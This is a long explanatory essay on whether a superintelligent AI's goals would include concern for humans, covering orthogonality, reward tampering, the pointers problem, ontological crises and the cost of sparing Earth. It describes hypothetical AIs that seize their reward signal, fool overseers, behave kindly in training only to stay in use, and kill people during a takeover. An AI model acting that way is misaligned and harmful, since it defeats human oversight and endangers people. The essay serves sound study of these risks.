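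In the first memoir, the humans build bridges for the colony and spear anteaters. They serve the ants' wants, as far as ants can have concepts of such things, but never study anything the ants don't need that day, so when a disease kills colony after colony, they don't know what to do. In a later memoir, the humans understand the fungus that causes the disease but may take only actions that ants can recognise. They may steer an infected ant away from the nest but may not treat it with an antifungal, and many colonies collapse.

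In another memoir, the humans may do whatever they like as long as the Ant Hill stays unchanged. To protect the ants, which don't know what a planet is, they fill Mars with laboratories and plan to move the Earth to safety as the sun evolves. Conitzer wonders whether the ants, who can't be asked, might have liked to spread to other planets, even if that meant slightly different anthills.

In the last memoir, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood what humans understand. It decides that they would probably like some ants to travel at close to the speed of light, so that those ants could watch other colonies develop faster. The members disagree about this, and the engineer who builds the spaceship hasn't had time to read all the theories. Conitzer doubts that the question has an answer, since an ant that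 could understand relativity would no longer be much like an ant.

The Council might give up and maximise the ants' pleasure minus their pain, acting on its own view of what is good for ants. This could be easier to work out, because nobody has to imagine an ant that understands physics, but it makes the normative assumption that the ants' good lies in pleasure rather than, say, the colony's survival. Conitzer also considers an AI that is far more intelligent than we are but, unlike the Council, has no access to what it is like to be human. People might be able to supply that information, in advance or as they went along.

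Ants are an extreme case because we cannot explain our options to them. If a superintelligence could explain most of its options to us, given time, we could tell it what we wanted. Conitzer allows for that possibility, though he doubts that everything important lies within human understanding. Even when people understand their options, what they want can differ from what is good for them. A doctor may know that a dieter would live longer without cake but not know whether she would give up cake for those extra years. A superintelligence that cared only about her good could take the cake away without finding out. One that meant to serve her wants might do the same if it attributed her eating cake to poor planning rather than to what she wanted. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann show that a system trying to maximise an imperfectly rational person's reward stands to gain by overriding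 her decisions, if only to make her pursue that reward more rationally.

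## How a goal comes to include humans, or leaves them out

If a superintelligence has overcome these difficulties and knows exactly what people want, what it does with that knowledge depends on its final goal. Three imaginary systems share a perfect model of humans and differ only in what they maximise. The first maximises a reward, a number from 0 to 10 that the staff of a paperclip factory send it every evening. The second maximises paperclips. The third maximises how many of the 1,000 people in the nearby town get what they want. Each system runs the factory for a year and can take one of three actions. Because they share a model, they agree on every prediction in the table (the numbers are invented).

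| Action | Total reward | Paperclips | Residents who get what they want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the factory quietly and clean up the river | 2,900 (2nd) | 40 million (2nd) | 950 (1st) |
| Seize the device that sends the reward, set it to 10 and guard it | 3,650 (1st) | 5 million (3rd) | 400 (2nd) |
| Knock down the town and build more factories | 100 (3rd) | 900 million (1st) | 0 (3rd) |

Each system picks the action with the highest number in one column. The paperclip system knocks down the town, even though it knows which residents will miss their houses most and what each would have paid to keep theirs. All three systems know which action the residents would hate most.

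The reward system and the paperclip system are both indifferent to humans, but both rank the quiet factory second. If the reward device were out of reach and the town too well defended to knock down, all three systems would clean up the river, and the residents couldn't tell from the cleanup which system they had.

### Any goal, in principle

The table is based on the assumption that a system with the same understanding of people could have any of the three goals. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is the broader claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a highly intelligent system whose goal was to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

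The formula for expected utility shows why the thesis is plausible. Someone could replace the scores U with any other function, even −U, and the system would predict and plan as well as before. Stuart Armstrong defends a narrower version of the thesis in *General purpose intelligence*. He first argues that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist, both as theoretical agents such as AIXI and as physically possible machines. He then argues that if humans can build an AI of human-level intelligence, they can build one with any of an extremely broad range of goals. Finally, he extends this to any superintelligence humans could build, directly or indirectly.

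The orthogonality thesis doesn't show which goals are likely. Any four digits can be the code for a bank card, but 1234 is much more common than 8068 because people choose the codes. Bostrom says in a note that the thesis also doesn't imply we could easily, in practice, give a superintelligence any goal we like, including one that respects humans. He thinks we could sometimes predict a system's goals from its origins. If its designers are competent, it will probably have the goal they intended. If they made it by copying and enhancing a human brain, it might inherit that person's motives, though either step could corrupt them. To conclude from the thesis that a superintelligence would be indifferent to us, we would need a further premise about how people will build it.

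### Whether understanding pain would be enough

Some philosophers doubt that a mind could fully understand a person's suffering and remain unmoved. David Pearce, a British philosopher who wants to abolish all suffering, applies this view to superintelligence. He thinks a system that knew every fact about agony except how it feels would be missing the most important one, and that a system that did know how agony feels would want to stop it, whoever was suffering.

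An essay on the Oxford University Press blog (2015) draws on Immanuel Kant to reach a similar conclusion. It argues that superintelligences can reliably benefit us only if they understand "from the inside" what it is like to have experiences that can be distressing and goals that can fail. They would also have to be rational agents, and if Kant is right, the values of rational agents converge. The essay suggests that this convergence might start with knowledge, which every rational agent wants because it helps with any goal.

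These arguments depend on what "understand" means. If it means predicting what people will feel and do, then a skilled torturer understands suffering very well and uses that knowledge to cause it. Pearce could answer that the torturer doesn't fully understand, because he doesn't feel his victim's pain as he feels his own. But if full understanding includes feeling, a superintelligence may not need full understanding. It could predict that noise will give the man next door a headache, and how he will describe it to his doctor, without having anything like a headache itself.

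A system without empathy may have no reason to acquire it, even if we show it how pleasant some human emotions are. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, considers an AI that wants only to fill the universe with tiny titanium cubes. The AI correctly predicts that if it rebuilt itself to pursue happiness, it would be happy and would never want to change back. It also predicts that there would be fewer cubes, so it declines. Most people would likewise refuse a pill that made them care only about titanium cubes, however glad they would be afterwards that they had taken it. But a system might have something like empathy from the start, and the supplement allows that language models may come to value some useful strategies for their own sake, as humans did.

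Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, make a different objection, which is that the standard argument that AI threatens human survival uses "intelligence" in two senses. When people say that a superintelligence would escape our control, they imagine a general intelligence like ours, but greater. When they say that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, they use the word to mean skill at reaching a given goal. Someone with general intelligence can also question a goal and set it aside, like an adult who lets a young child win at chess. An ordinary chess program can't do that, but it isn't dangerous either, because it considers nothing beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to realise that it could win more games by, say, taking over the electricity supply. Müller and Cannon ask why a program that can think about the wider world would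 never consider whether winning at chess is worth it.

Müller and Cannon give the example of a hugely improved Go program. On the standard view, it can think that it won't win if someone turns it off, but it can't think that stabbing a human hurts them and that it should therefore avoid doing so. The second thought combines a prediction, that stabbing hurts, with a conclusion, that the program should avoid it. A program that dealt with people would need the prediction. Supporters of the orthogonality thesis can agree that a system could consider the conclusion, and deny only that it must accept it. A paperclip maximiser could read all of moral philosophy and compare its goal with a thousand others. But it needs some standard for the comparison, and if its only standard is the number of paperclips, its present goal will rank highest. The mathematician Häggström (2021) also replied to Müller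 and Cannon, concluding that the argument for existential risk is "very much alive and kicking".

Müller and Cannon might call this answer relativism, the view that no goal is better than any other except by the standards of some goal. They say that anyone who relies on relativism should say so and defend it. They also point out that humans reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the result, but they acknowledge that we often do this because our goals conflict. A man who grew up wanting only to count grains of sand might get lonely and decide to spend less time counting. A system with a single goal would have no such conflict. Their objection is stronger against a system with many half-formed goals, which might have to decide between them. Humans could gain or lose from that decision, depending on the goals.

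Both sides can agree about everything the system would know. They disagree about two claims. The first is that somebody's pain, or a moral truth, gives every mind that grasps it a reason to act, whatever that mind already wants. The second is that grasping the reason would be enough to move that mind to act. Moral realists who expect values to converge accept both claims. Subjectivists about ethics reject the first, because they think an agent's reasons depend on what it would want after ideal reflection. On this view, if a woman and a paperclip maximiser would still want different things after ideal reflection, nothing further can settle which of them is right. The maximiser would need to know what she would pay for, fight for or accept in a trade, but it wouldn't need any idea of what is good for her. If it asked itself what it ought to want, it might conclude that it ought to want paperclips.

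Bostrom's thesis could be true even if the realists are right that moral facts motivate anyone who fully comprehends them. A system might be superb at planning but lack some faculty that full comprehension requires, or it might have another desire strong enough to override the moral motive.

Moral realism also wouldn't guarantee that the moral truth is in our favour. Müller and Cannon think some arguments support human extinction as the ethically best outcome, and that a superintelligence might accept them, perhaps without harming anyone. They don't advocate this conclusion, but this possibility shows that a superintelligence could be moral without wanting humanity to continue.

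### A genie that understands the wish

If understanding alone doesn't produce concern for humans, developers will have to put that concern into the system's goal. Telling a superintelligence what they want may not be enough. Even if any system smart enough to be dangerous would understand the request perfectly, it could still have a different goal, like the paperclip system that knocked down the town.

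The obvious way to include humans is to give a superintelligence the goal of doing what people mean. We manage this with each other most of the time. Schneier on Security's *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* (2026) points out that nobody can list every exception to a request, so a listener has to guess from the context or ask. A friend may bring you a hot coffee when you wanted it iced, but will rarely misunderstand you more than that.

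A superintelligence could probably guess what its developers mean better than any friend could. But they may have to give it a goal long before it becomes superintelligent, while it is still too simple to understand them. They could tell it to adopt humane goals once it is clever enough to know what "humane" means, but they would have to give the early system a test for recognising those goals. If the test is slightly wrong, the finished system may see exactly where the mistake is, know that its developers would be horrified, and still apply the test unchanged.

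Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* describes an Outcome Pump, a device that keeps resetting time until the outcome its user specified occurs. It has a Regret Button for emergencies, and it treats any future in which someone presses that button as extremely undesirable. As the user reaches for the button, a burning beam falls and crushes them. This counts as a success because the user never pressed the button. In a later note, Yudkowsky said his point was about what we must get a system to want, regardless of what it can understand.

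In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, Loosemore argues that the AIs in such stories are incoherent. One example is the "maverick nanny with a dopamine drip" in his subtitle, an AI that tries to make people happy by drugging them. He argues that a real system would probably detect the incoherence and modify itself to become more stable and probably safer. This might happen if the system already aimed to do what its makers meant, because it could then recognise the drip as a mistake by its own standards. But the paperclip system's beliefs about the residents don't contradict its goal, so it has no incoherence to repair.

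Developers now train a language model first to predict human text, which teaches it a great deal about what people mean, and then to follow instructions. If the model has already formed something close to our concept of a human by the second stage, as the natural abstraction hypothesis would suggest, developers only have to connect the model's goal to that concept rather than define it themselves. This is easier, but they could still connect the goal to something else without noticing.

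### Humans, or the number that reports on them

Suppose developers want a system to value human wellbeing. Every evening, a panel checks how the 1,000 residents are and sends the system a reward from 0 to 10. The system has to work out whether its goal is for the residents to be well or to receive a high number. As long as the panel does its job properly, both hypotheses predict the same reward every evening, so the rewards never change the odds between them.

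The system could distinguish them by experiment. Suppose it starts with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of wellbeing. One evening, when the residents are doing badly, it tampers with the panel's line and sends itself a 10. If the reward tracked wellbeing, a 10 would be unlikely that night, perhaps 1 in 100. If the reward is simply the number that arrives, a 10 is certain. When a 10 arrives, the odds become about 11 to 1 in favour of the number. Every such test will give the same result, because the system's reward is whatever number it receives.

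Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that, given a few assumptions, an advanced agent that learns its goal from rewards will face this ambiguity. The agent may conclude that sending the reward was itself what satisfied us, and "no observation can refute that". It would then have a reason to take control of its own reward, like the reward system in the table. Its goal would no longer include humans, even though every reward the panel sent was about them.

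A system that gives itself a 10 every evening could still be dangerous, because it could always use more energy to make an interruption a little less likely. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* reports that, under two assumptions, Cohen and colleagues expect a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind to outcompete us for energy, leaving none for growing food. They discuss several remedies, such as systems that consider only the near future or imitate people, and raise concerns about each.

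*Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering* (Everitt, Kumar and Hutter) proposes that a system should judge every plan by its current reward function. If that function scores the residents' health, a plan to replace it with one that always gives a 10 will score badly, because it would make nobody healthier. The AI that wanted titanium cubes turned down happiness for the same reason. This protects a goal that includes humans once the system has it, but the system could still be wrong about how those humans are doing. If it judges the residents' health from hospital records, forged records will earn a high score too. *Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues) therefore treats tampering with the function and tampering with its inputs as separate problems.

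Cohen and colleagues' argument applies to systems that plan to get reward. But a system trained by reward might not pursue it, because training strengthens whatever behaviour came before a high score. The system could end up valuing the residents' wellbeing, or the sight of people smiling at the panel. Hear This Idea's podcast page *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* lists, among the interview's topics, whether such systems really pursue reward. If they don't, valuing the signal is only one way a goal could leave out the people it was meant to concern.

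### What the pictures don't show

Instead of using rewards, developers could ask people which futures they prefer. John Wentworth's 2020 essay *The Pointers Problem* imagines an AI that shows him pictures of possible worlds and asks him to rank them. In one world, a genocide is taking place in an obscure country. It isn't in the pictures, so he ranks that world about the same as one without a genocide, though he would prefer the second if he knew about the genocide.

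A genocide hidden from us is a latent variable, something in our model of the world that we don't observe directly. Much of what people value is like this. *The pointers problem distilled* gives the examples of someone else's experience of happiness and the condition of beings we don't know exist. An AI that relied only on our rankings of what we observe would have no objection to suffering that we couldn't see.

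Suppose a woman judges hospitals by z, the number of patients they cure, but sees only x, what an inspector sees on a visit. An AI with plan a could use either of two scores:

how good it looks to her = Σ P_her(z | x) × z

how good it is by her own standard = Σ P_AI(z | a) × z

One plan cures 90 patients out of 100 but leaves the wards shabby, so the woman would guess that it cured 70. Another cures 20, moves the rest out of sight and repaints the wards, and she would guess 99. Scoring the plans by her guess favours the second, by 99 to 70, while scoring them by actual cures favours the first, by 90 to 20. If the AI uses her guess as the score, a perfect model of her doesn't help, because it makes her easier to fool. A sequel to *The Pointers Problem* makes the same point about choosing whatever a perfectly modelled human would approve of.

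To use the second score, the AI has to find her z in its own model, which may not contain it. A better model may divide up the world differently, so that none of its variables matches her idea of a cure. What she wants may also depend on a false belief. If she wants her grandmother's ghost to be at peace, an accurate model will contain her wish but no ghost.

The same problem arises with the concept "human". Developers see bodies, hear voices and read messages, and infer that there are people behind them. They could give a system a billion examples of humans, but nearly all would also be examples of living bodies of a certain species, and of things that can hold a conversation. The system could attach its goal to any of these categories and fit the examples equally well.

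### Does an upload count?

The difference would matter if somebody scanned a person's brain and ran a working copy of it, usually called an upload, on a computer. The table shows how three possible meanings of "human" would apply to an upload and to some other cases.

| What "human" means to the system | Ordinary adult | Patient in a permanent coma | Upload | Chatbot that imitates a dead man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
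| A living body of our species | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Something that converses like a person | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Something with a person's experiences | Yes | Probably not | Only if uploads have experiences | Probably not |

A system with the first meaning might delete uploads to free up a computer, while one with the second might let the residents die and keep chatbots that talk like them. Either system could know that its developers would object. The developers might also disagree with each other about uploads, since most people have never had to decide whether an upload counts as human.

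Even a goal that fits its makers' concept can stop being well defined when the system improves its model of the world. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent that knows classical physics and has to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. When it adopts quantum theory, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, it can't tell which outcomes it prefers until it translates its utility function into the new terms.

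The paper proposes a translation φ that matches each state of the new model with one or more states of the old one, each with a probability. The utility of a new state s′ is then

U_new(s′) = Σ φ(s | s′) × U_old(s),

summing over the old states s. To find φ, a program also looks for a translation in the other direction, and adjusts both until each model can stand in for the other as well as possible. For example, it translates a new state into the old model, predicts there what an action would do, and translates the result back. The result should be close to what the new model predicts. The two models should also make similar predictions about what the agent's sensors will detect.

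In the test case, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that there are five squares. In the best of ten runs, the program matched each end with the old end, and the second and fourth squares with the old second and third. It split the middle square about equally between the old second and third. The agent therefore still goes to the right-hand end, as most people would expect. If its goal had been to stand in the third square, the same translation would have given full value to the new fourth square and about half value to the middle one.

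"Human" may lack a clear match in the new model, like the third square and unlike the end of the corridor. Suppose a system's goal is to have as many humans as possible, and its old model contains humans and objects but no uploads. If φ matches an upload with "human" at a probability of 0.5, the system will count each upload as half a human. If 1,000 uploads cost as much to run as one person costs to feed and house, it will replace the person with the uploads, which it counts as 500 humans. It would do the same at a probability of 0.002, because the uploads would still count as two humans. At zero, deleting every upload would not count against its goal.

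The probability would depend on what the system had been able to observe and do. If the system had only exchanged messages with people, an upload would match "human" almost perfectly, because the upload would give the same kind of answers. If the system had also served people lunch and taken their temperature, the upload would be a worse match. Naming one of the old states "human" wouldn't help, because de Blanc requires a translation that ignores labels.

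The paper calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. The program also found different solutions from different starting points, so two copies of a system might translate the same goal differently. A system could avoid translating by keeping its old categories and adding detail beneath them, much as chemists still talk about water after learning quantum theory. Its goal would still apply to ordinary people, but the system would have to decide whether uploaded minds were human.

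Another way to avoid the crisis is to define the goal by the system's inputs, as AIXI does, because a reward signal remains a reward signal whatever the system learns about physics. But de Blanc objects that we care about changes in the world, and the signal is only a proxy for them. So the goal least affected by a change in the system's categories is one that doesn't refer to humans.

Gillis, in *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises*, suspects that any mind capable of original science has to be open to changes in its values. Gillis thinks this broadly rules out paperclip maximisers but leaves many other dangerous AIs possible. But if values do change in this way, an AI whose goal includes humans could stop caring about them, just as a paperclip maximiser could lose interest in paperclips.

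A system might remove humans from its goal on purpose. Bostrom points out that if part of a utility function is expensive to store or process, and is very unlikely to affect a decision, the system has a reason to delete it. Suppose a system values both paperclips and humans and sends a small probe to a galaxy where it expects to find no people. It might save memory by giving the probe only the part of its goal about paperclips.

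## Whether slight concern is likely, and whether it would be enough

Developers who fail to build a superintelligence that serves people might still build one that gives people a little weight. Even one part in a million could be enough if sparing humans took less than a millionth of its resources.

### The price of sparing Earth

Some people expect a superintelligence to leave us alone because the solar system is so large that it would have no use for Earth. Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, answers them by working out what Earth's light would be worth to a system that had surrounded the Sun with solar collectors. At Earth's distance d, sunlight has spread over a sphere of area 4πd². Earth, with radius r, catches only the light that falls on a disc of area πr². With both distances in metres, its share is

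πr² / 4πd² = (6.4 × 10⁶)² / (4 × (1.5 × 10¹¹)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or slightly less than half a billionth. The system would lose that share of its income if it left a gap for Earth's light. The same share of the French businessman Bernard Arnault's fortune, which Yudkowsky puts at $170 billion, is about $77. Arnault, he points out, is not going to send you $77.

Yudkowsky argues that a low price is no reason to buy something you don't want. Arnault could easily spend $77 on a cookie if he wanted one, but his wanting it would explain the purchase much better than his wealth would. Even if he spent $77 at a time on random things, his money would run out after about 2.2 billion purchases, so he would probably never buy any particular item.

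A system that wanted people alive could sustain them with a small part of the sunlight that reaches Earth, so the size of the solar system would matter little to it. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion bodies need about 800 gigawatts. That is roughly one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth, although growing food would take much more.

Readers discussing *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* on LessWrong objected that Arnault does give money away. One put his donations at around $100 million, more than a million times $77. Anyone who expected a man that rich to give a little to strangers would have been right. Others replied that he gives to causes he has picked, such as the rebuilding of Notre-Dame, and has no particular reason to pick you. Another reader thought the comparison unfair because humanity would only be asking to keep something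 it already has. These objections don't refute Yudkowsky's claim about a system that gives humans zero weight, but Arnault is a poor example of one because he evidently gives some weight to other people.

The argument also assumes that the system wants as much energy as it can get. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that escapes to the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothers nobody. He says its developer would call that a failure and build another AI. He expects companies to keep training systems to solve harder problems, and so to end up with systems that pursue their goals tenaciously. An undemanding superintelligence may be possible, but his argument fails only if every superintelligence is undemanding.

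Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks sparing humans would set an AI back mainly by delaying it, rather than by depriving it of sunlight. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he considers an AI that builds industry as fast as it can and kills people as a by-product, for instance by boiling the oceans. He thinks keeping people alive would probably slow this AI down by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He estimates that it would lose well under a billionth of the resources that AIs will eventually be able to reach.

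By a rough calculation, a delay would lose very little of the reachable universe. The universe is expanding, so distant galaxies are passing out of reach. A probe that left today at almost the speed of light could eventually reach places that are now up to about 16.5 billion light years away. Each year of waiting reduces that distance by about one light year. Volume is proportional to the cube of distance, so a year's delay loses about 3 / (16.5 × 10⁹), or 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰, of the reachable volume, and a month's delay loses about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹.

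These are shares of everything within reach, whereas Yudkowsky's figure is a share of one star's output. If a system went on to collect the light of a billion stars, leaving the gap in front of Earth would reduce the energy it collected by less than a billionth of a billionth.

### How small a weight would do

Suppose we measure value on a scale where everything the system could ever reach is worth 1 to it if it spends it all on its other goals. Sparing humans uses up a share C. Let V be the value it places on their survival, from 0 to 1, and let w be the weight of humans in its final goals. The system spares them if

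w × V > C.

The table sets V to 1. The first loss it lists is Greenblatt's estimate for scanning people's brains and keeping them only as software, which he thinks might be a trillionth or less. The next two come from the calculation about delay, and the last is deliberately high.

| What sparing humans takes | Cost C | Weight of zero | Weight of a trillionth | Weight of a millionth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
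| Keeping them as software | 10⁻¹² | No | Breaks even | Yes |
| A month's delay | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | No | No | Yes |
| A year's delay | 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | No | No | Yes |
| A full billionth of all resources | 10⁻⁹ | No | No | Yes |

A system with a weight of a millionth would accept a sacrifice a thousand times larger than the largest of these. With a weight of a trillionth, it wouldn't wait even a month, so people could survive only as software, if at all. With a weight of zero, it wouldn't accept even the smallest sacrifice to keep people alive.

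Nate Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* describes an AI that gives humans no weight. Such an AI could take the energy in living things as well as the Sun's, as long as collecting it used less energy than it yielded. People who had just built one superintelligence might also build another, and Soares thinks the AI would find it easier to take them apart than to guard against that. One reader replied that even several superintelligent guards for every human would use far less than a trillionth of the AI's resources. An AI with a slight reason to keep us would accept that, but an indifferent one would have no reason to provide the guards.

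A system could also lose much more by sparing people than the table suggests. If it discounts the future by 5 per cent a year, a month's delay loses it about 0.4 per cent of everything it values, some 4,000 times the loss that a weight of a millionth would justify. Greenblatt notes that such an impatient system would also have less reason to seize power and would be more willing to make deals with people. The loss could also be large if several AIs were racing each other. One that waited a few days could lose most of its share, even though the delay would make almost no difference to AIs as a group. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, commenting on Soares's essay, called this kind of conflict the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover.

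Greenblatt adds that a system might never act on a tiny priority, just as people and companies often neglect theirs. The inequality also covers only what the system would give up by leaving people alive once it is in control. An AI that wasn't sure of winning might kill billions while taking power, and a weight of a millionth would do little to restrain it.

A reader of Yudkowsky's essay made the same point with money. Suppose an AI would pay one dollar for your survival. If it is taking the Earth apart, you will need a place in a space habitat with air and food, which costs more than a dollar.

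### Where a little kindness might come from

Christiano made the fullest case for slight concern in 2023, in online exchanges with Soares. He uses "kindness" to mean giving weight to what existing weak agents want. He doesn't claim that AI would make large sacrifices for us. He thinks an AI takeover would have about an even chance of killing billions of people and that we should try hard to avoid one.

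His evidence comes from humans. We eat cows, but many people care slightly about what cows want, and we wouldn't kill them all for an arbitrarily small gain. He thinks humanity would give much more than a millionth of its resources to protecting whatever weak agents existed. The world economy produces about $100 trillion a year, so a millionth of that is $100 million and a trillionth is $100. In his comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he says most societies would spend more than a trillionth of their resources on all sorts of things, including treating fictional characters well and respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

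Humans are only one example, but Christiano denies that we chose the question to suit ourselves. He argues that any species about to build a powerful AI would want to know whether it would be kind, whereas asking whether it would like art would reflect a peculiarity of our own.

He also argues that training would barely select against such a small weight. A system that gives a millionth of its effort to humans does about a millionth worse at everything else, which is too little for training to detect. Whether it ends up with such a weight therefore depends mainly on inductive bias, a learning method's tendency to reach some solutions over others that fit its training equally well. Slight concern might therefore survive training if it arose, but this argument gives no reason to expect it to arise.

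Christiano first suggests that a system's values may be a jumble, and that each value is another chance for it to end up with some kindness. Suppose a system has 1,000 separate values, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of including a little kindness. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one value includes some is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. If all 1,000 values depend on the same accident of training, the probability is only 0.1 per cent. Nobody knows the real numbers, but the example shows why he expects systems with a jumble of values to be kinder than those with simpler values.

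He also suggests that AI could become kind because developers train it to imitate people, who are often kind, and to behave kindly itself. He thinks this training is at least as likely to produce kindness as anything in human evolution was. But kind behaviour is weak evidence of concern, since a system whose only goal was to make paperclips would also behave kindly in training if it had to do so to stay in use.

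Yudkowsky attributes human kindness to a long list of accidents, such as our ancestors trading favours, living among allies, and using empathy to predict each other. He thinks evolved aliens might have only a small chance of repeating such a history, and that AI has practically none. Christiano replies that a long list makes kindness look less unusual, because it suggests that many different conditions can produce it. If many factors each contribute a little, a mind that lacks ours may have others that also lead to kindness.

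Christiano finds one opposing argument more convincing. Evolution shaped human kindness while we were fairly stupid, and might have removed it if selection had continued as we became smarter. Developers do keep training AI as it becomes more capable. But he thinks this would remove kindness only if kindness were a disadvantage in training. Repeated training on tasks where it was a serious handicap would eventually eliminate it.

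### What the weight is on

Soares grants that if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on satisfying our preferences in exactly the right way, people alive today might well have an enjoyable future. He doubts that it would be the right way. An AI might give everyone a budget of wishes, and only the most careful people would avoid ruining themselves. And how should it satisfy the preferences of a baby? It could keep the baby as it is or help it grow up, and the baby's present wants don't settle which. (People's behaviour leaves much the same ambiguity about their interests.)

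*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, supposes for the sake of argument that an AI gives a millionth or a billionth of the universe to "free people getting what they want". The AI might then freeze humanity's values as they were in the 2020s, or steer them towards its own tastes. It might count nearly every living thing as a person and build a paradise for nematode worms, which outnumber all other animals. To save matter, it might move everyone into a simulation and leave them alone, and the first person to master the simulation would become a permanent dictator. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations and expect the real outcome to be stranger, if an AI cares even this much.

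They also distinguish two senses of "partly aligned". One AI has all our values but gives them little weight, and the other has only some of our values. The first might give us a small but good future, but the second might not, however heavily it weighed the values it had. For example, an AI that shared everything we care about except novelty might repeat the same best day forever.

Soares's other objection is that something similar to humans might satisfy an AI's values better than humans do. He would probably pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of all the fish in the world. But he would rather spend the $5 on fish that ended up wiser and learned the meaning of friendship, because that fits better with the rest of his values. The supplement similarly argues that a mature humanity might conserve the natural world but remove the parasites that eat animals alive, and that an AI that wanted to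 preserve humans would probably want to change some things about them too.

In terms of the inequality, the system has to compare us with the alternatives as well as with the cost. It replaces people with a substitute if

w × V(substitute) − C(substitute) > w × V(people) − C(people).

Suppose a superintelligence values people at 0.8 and a substitute for them at 1, and that each uses a hundred-billionth of its resources. If it gives humans a weight of a millionth, it gains 2 × 10⁻⁷ by choosing the substitute. If it gives them a weight of a thousandth, it gains a thousand times as much, so the higher weight gives it a stronger reason to replace them.

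It could keep both, since both would take so few of its resources. Soares considers a version of this reply, in which we copy an alien civilisation, grant one copy its wishes and teach the other copy friendship, but he doubts that we would. His doubt seems reasonable for a system that sets aside a fixed amount of resources for things like humans, because it would use them all on whatever it valued most for the resources used. His doubt seems much less reasonable for a system that separately values the survival of the people who already exist.

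*Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, also in the supplement, applies the argument to an AI that values interesting things. We might interest it, but other arrangements of our matter would almost certainly interest it more. An AI that valued its own history might keep us as a digital record of where our atoms were.

In his essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes being nice from wanting matter arranged in a certain way. A system that wants the universe to contain as much pleasure as possible would replace human bodies with something that produces pleasure more efficiently, much as a paperclip maximiser would replace them with paperclips. A nice agent gives some weight to what others want because they want it, so if they don't want to die, that alone is a reason to spare them. Carlsmith discusses Yudkowsky's thought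 experiment about a man who wakes up inside a computer owned by slow-moving aliens with values different from his. A nice man wouldn't kill them all to escape, even if he could do so safely.

The replacement argument is strong if a system likes things resembling humans, but weak if it has Carlsmith's kind of niceness, because most people don't want to be replaced by something better. Soares and Christiano disagree about how easily training would produce something like niceness.

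Christiano thinks Soares makes the target look narrower than it is. He argues that if we were trying to help some creatures and they hated our plan, most of us would try another. Only an unusual person, such as a utilitarian who hadn't thought it through, would go ahead with a plan the creatures considered no better than murder. He imagines a weaker species discussing whether humans are about to kill them all. One of them hopes humans care a tiny bit and will leave them a trillionth of the universe. Another is sure the humans' idea of help will be as bad as death. Christiano finds the second prediction implausible, because people who try to respect others' preferences usually give some weight to their independence.

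Soares answered that the creatures might never object. They might agree to each step and end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start, like teenagers with the power to commit themselves permanently to a foolish philosophy. But another participant pointed out that anyone afraid of doing such damage could leave the creatures alone. That would be far better for humans than extinction, and a system would need very little understanding of our deeper interests to leave us alone.

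Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, raised a different doubt. He can imagine an AI of roughly human ability that cares about what existing people want, but he expects that idea to change beyond recognition as the AI becomes more capable and reflects on it. People once cared about the gods of the sky and the spirits that made plants grow. They stopped because they came to think that no such beings existed, without deciding to be cruel to them. The AI might likewise stop caring about "what existing humans want" if, on reflection, it saw no reason to favour people who happen to be alive over better ones it could create.

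Christiano doubts that humans would give up nearly all their kindness towards existing creatures if they had longer to think. Another participant argued that agents who are even slightly kind would steer their development away from any result that horrified them. This is the usual argument that a system protects its goals, applied to a goal that favours us. The argument works only if the system can foresee how its values will change, which is harder for a mind that is still working out what its concepts refer to.

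The exchange somewhat raised Soares's estimate of the chance that an unaligned AI would keep existing humans and distort them in some way instead of killing them. By the end he put that chance at 1 in 1,000 or higher.

### Horses, ants and distant buyers

Even a system with no concern for humans would spare them if it gained by doing so. One hope is that it would gain from trade because of comparative advantage, the economist David Ricardo's principle that two parties can both benefit from trading even if one is better at making everything. Yudkowsky illustrates this with two countries. Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. If both want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50 without trading. If Freedonia makes 30 extra buns and swaps them for 15 Sylvanian hot dogs, Freedonia works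 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

But the calculation assumes that Sylvania continues to exist. Freedonia might gain more by taking Sylvania's land than by trading with it. Ricardo's principle didn't protect horses once cars arrived, because a horse's work was no longer always worth its hay. Humans would likewise have to produce more with the sunlight they use than the system could produce with it. Soares adds that a capable enough AI could turn our atoms into a better trading partner.

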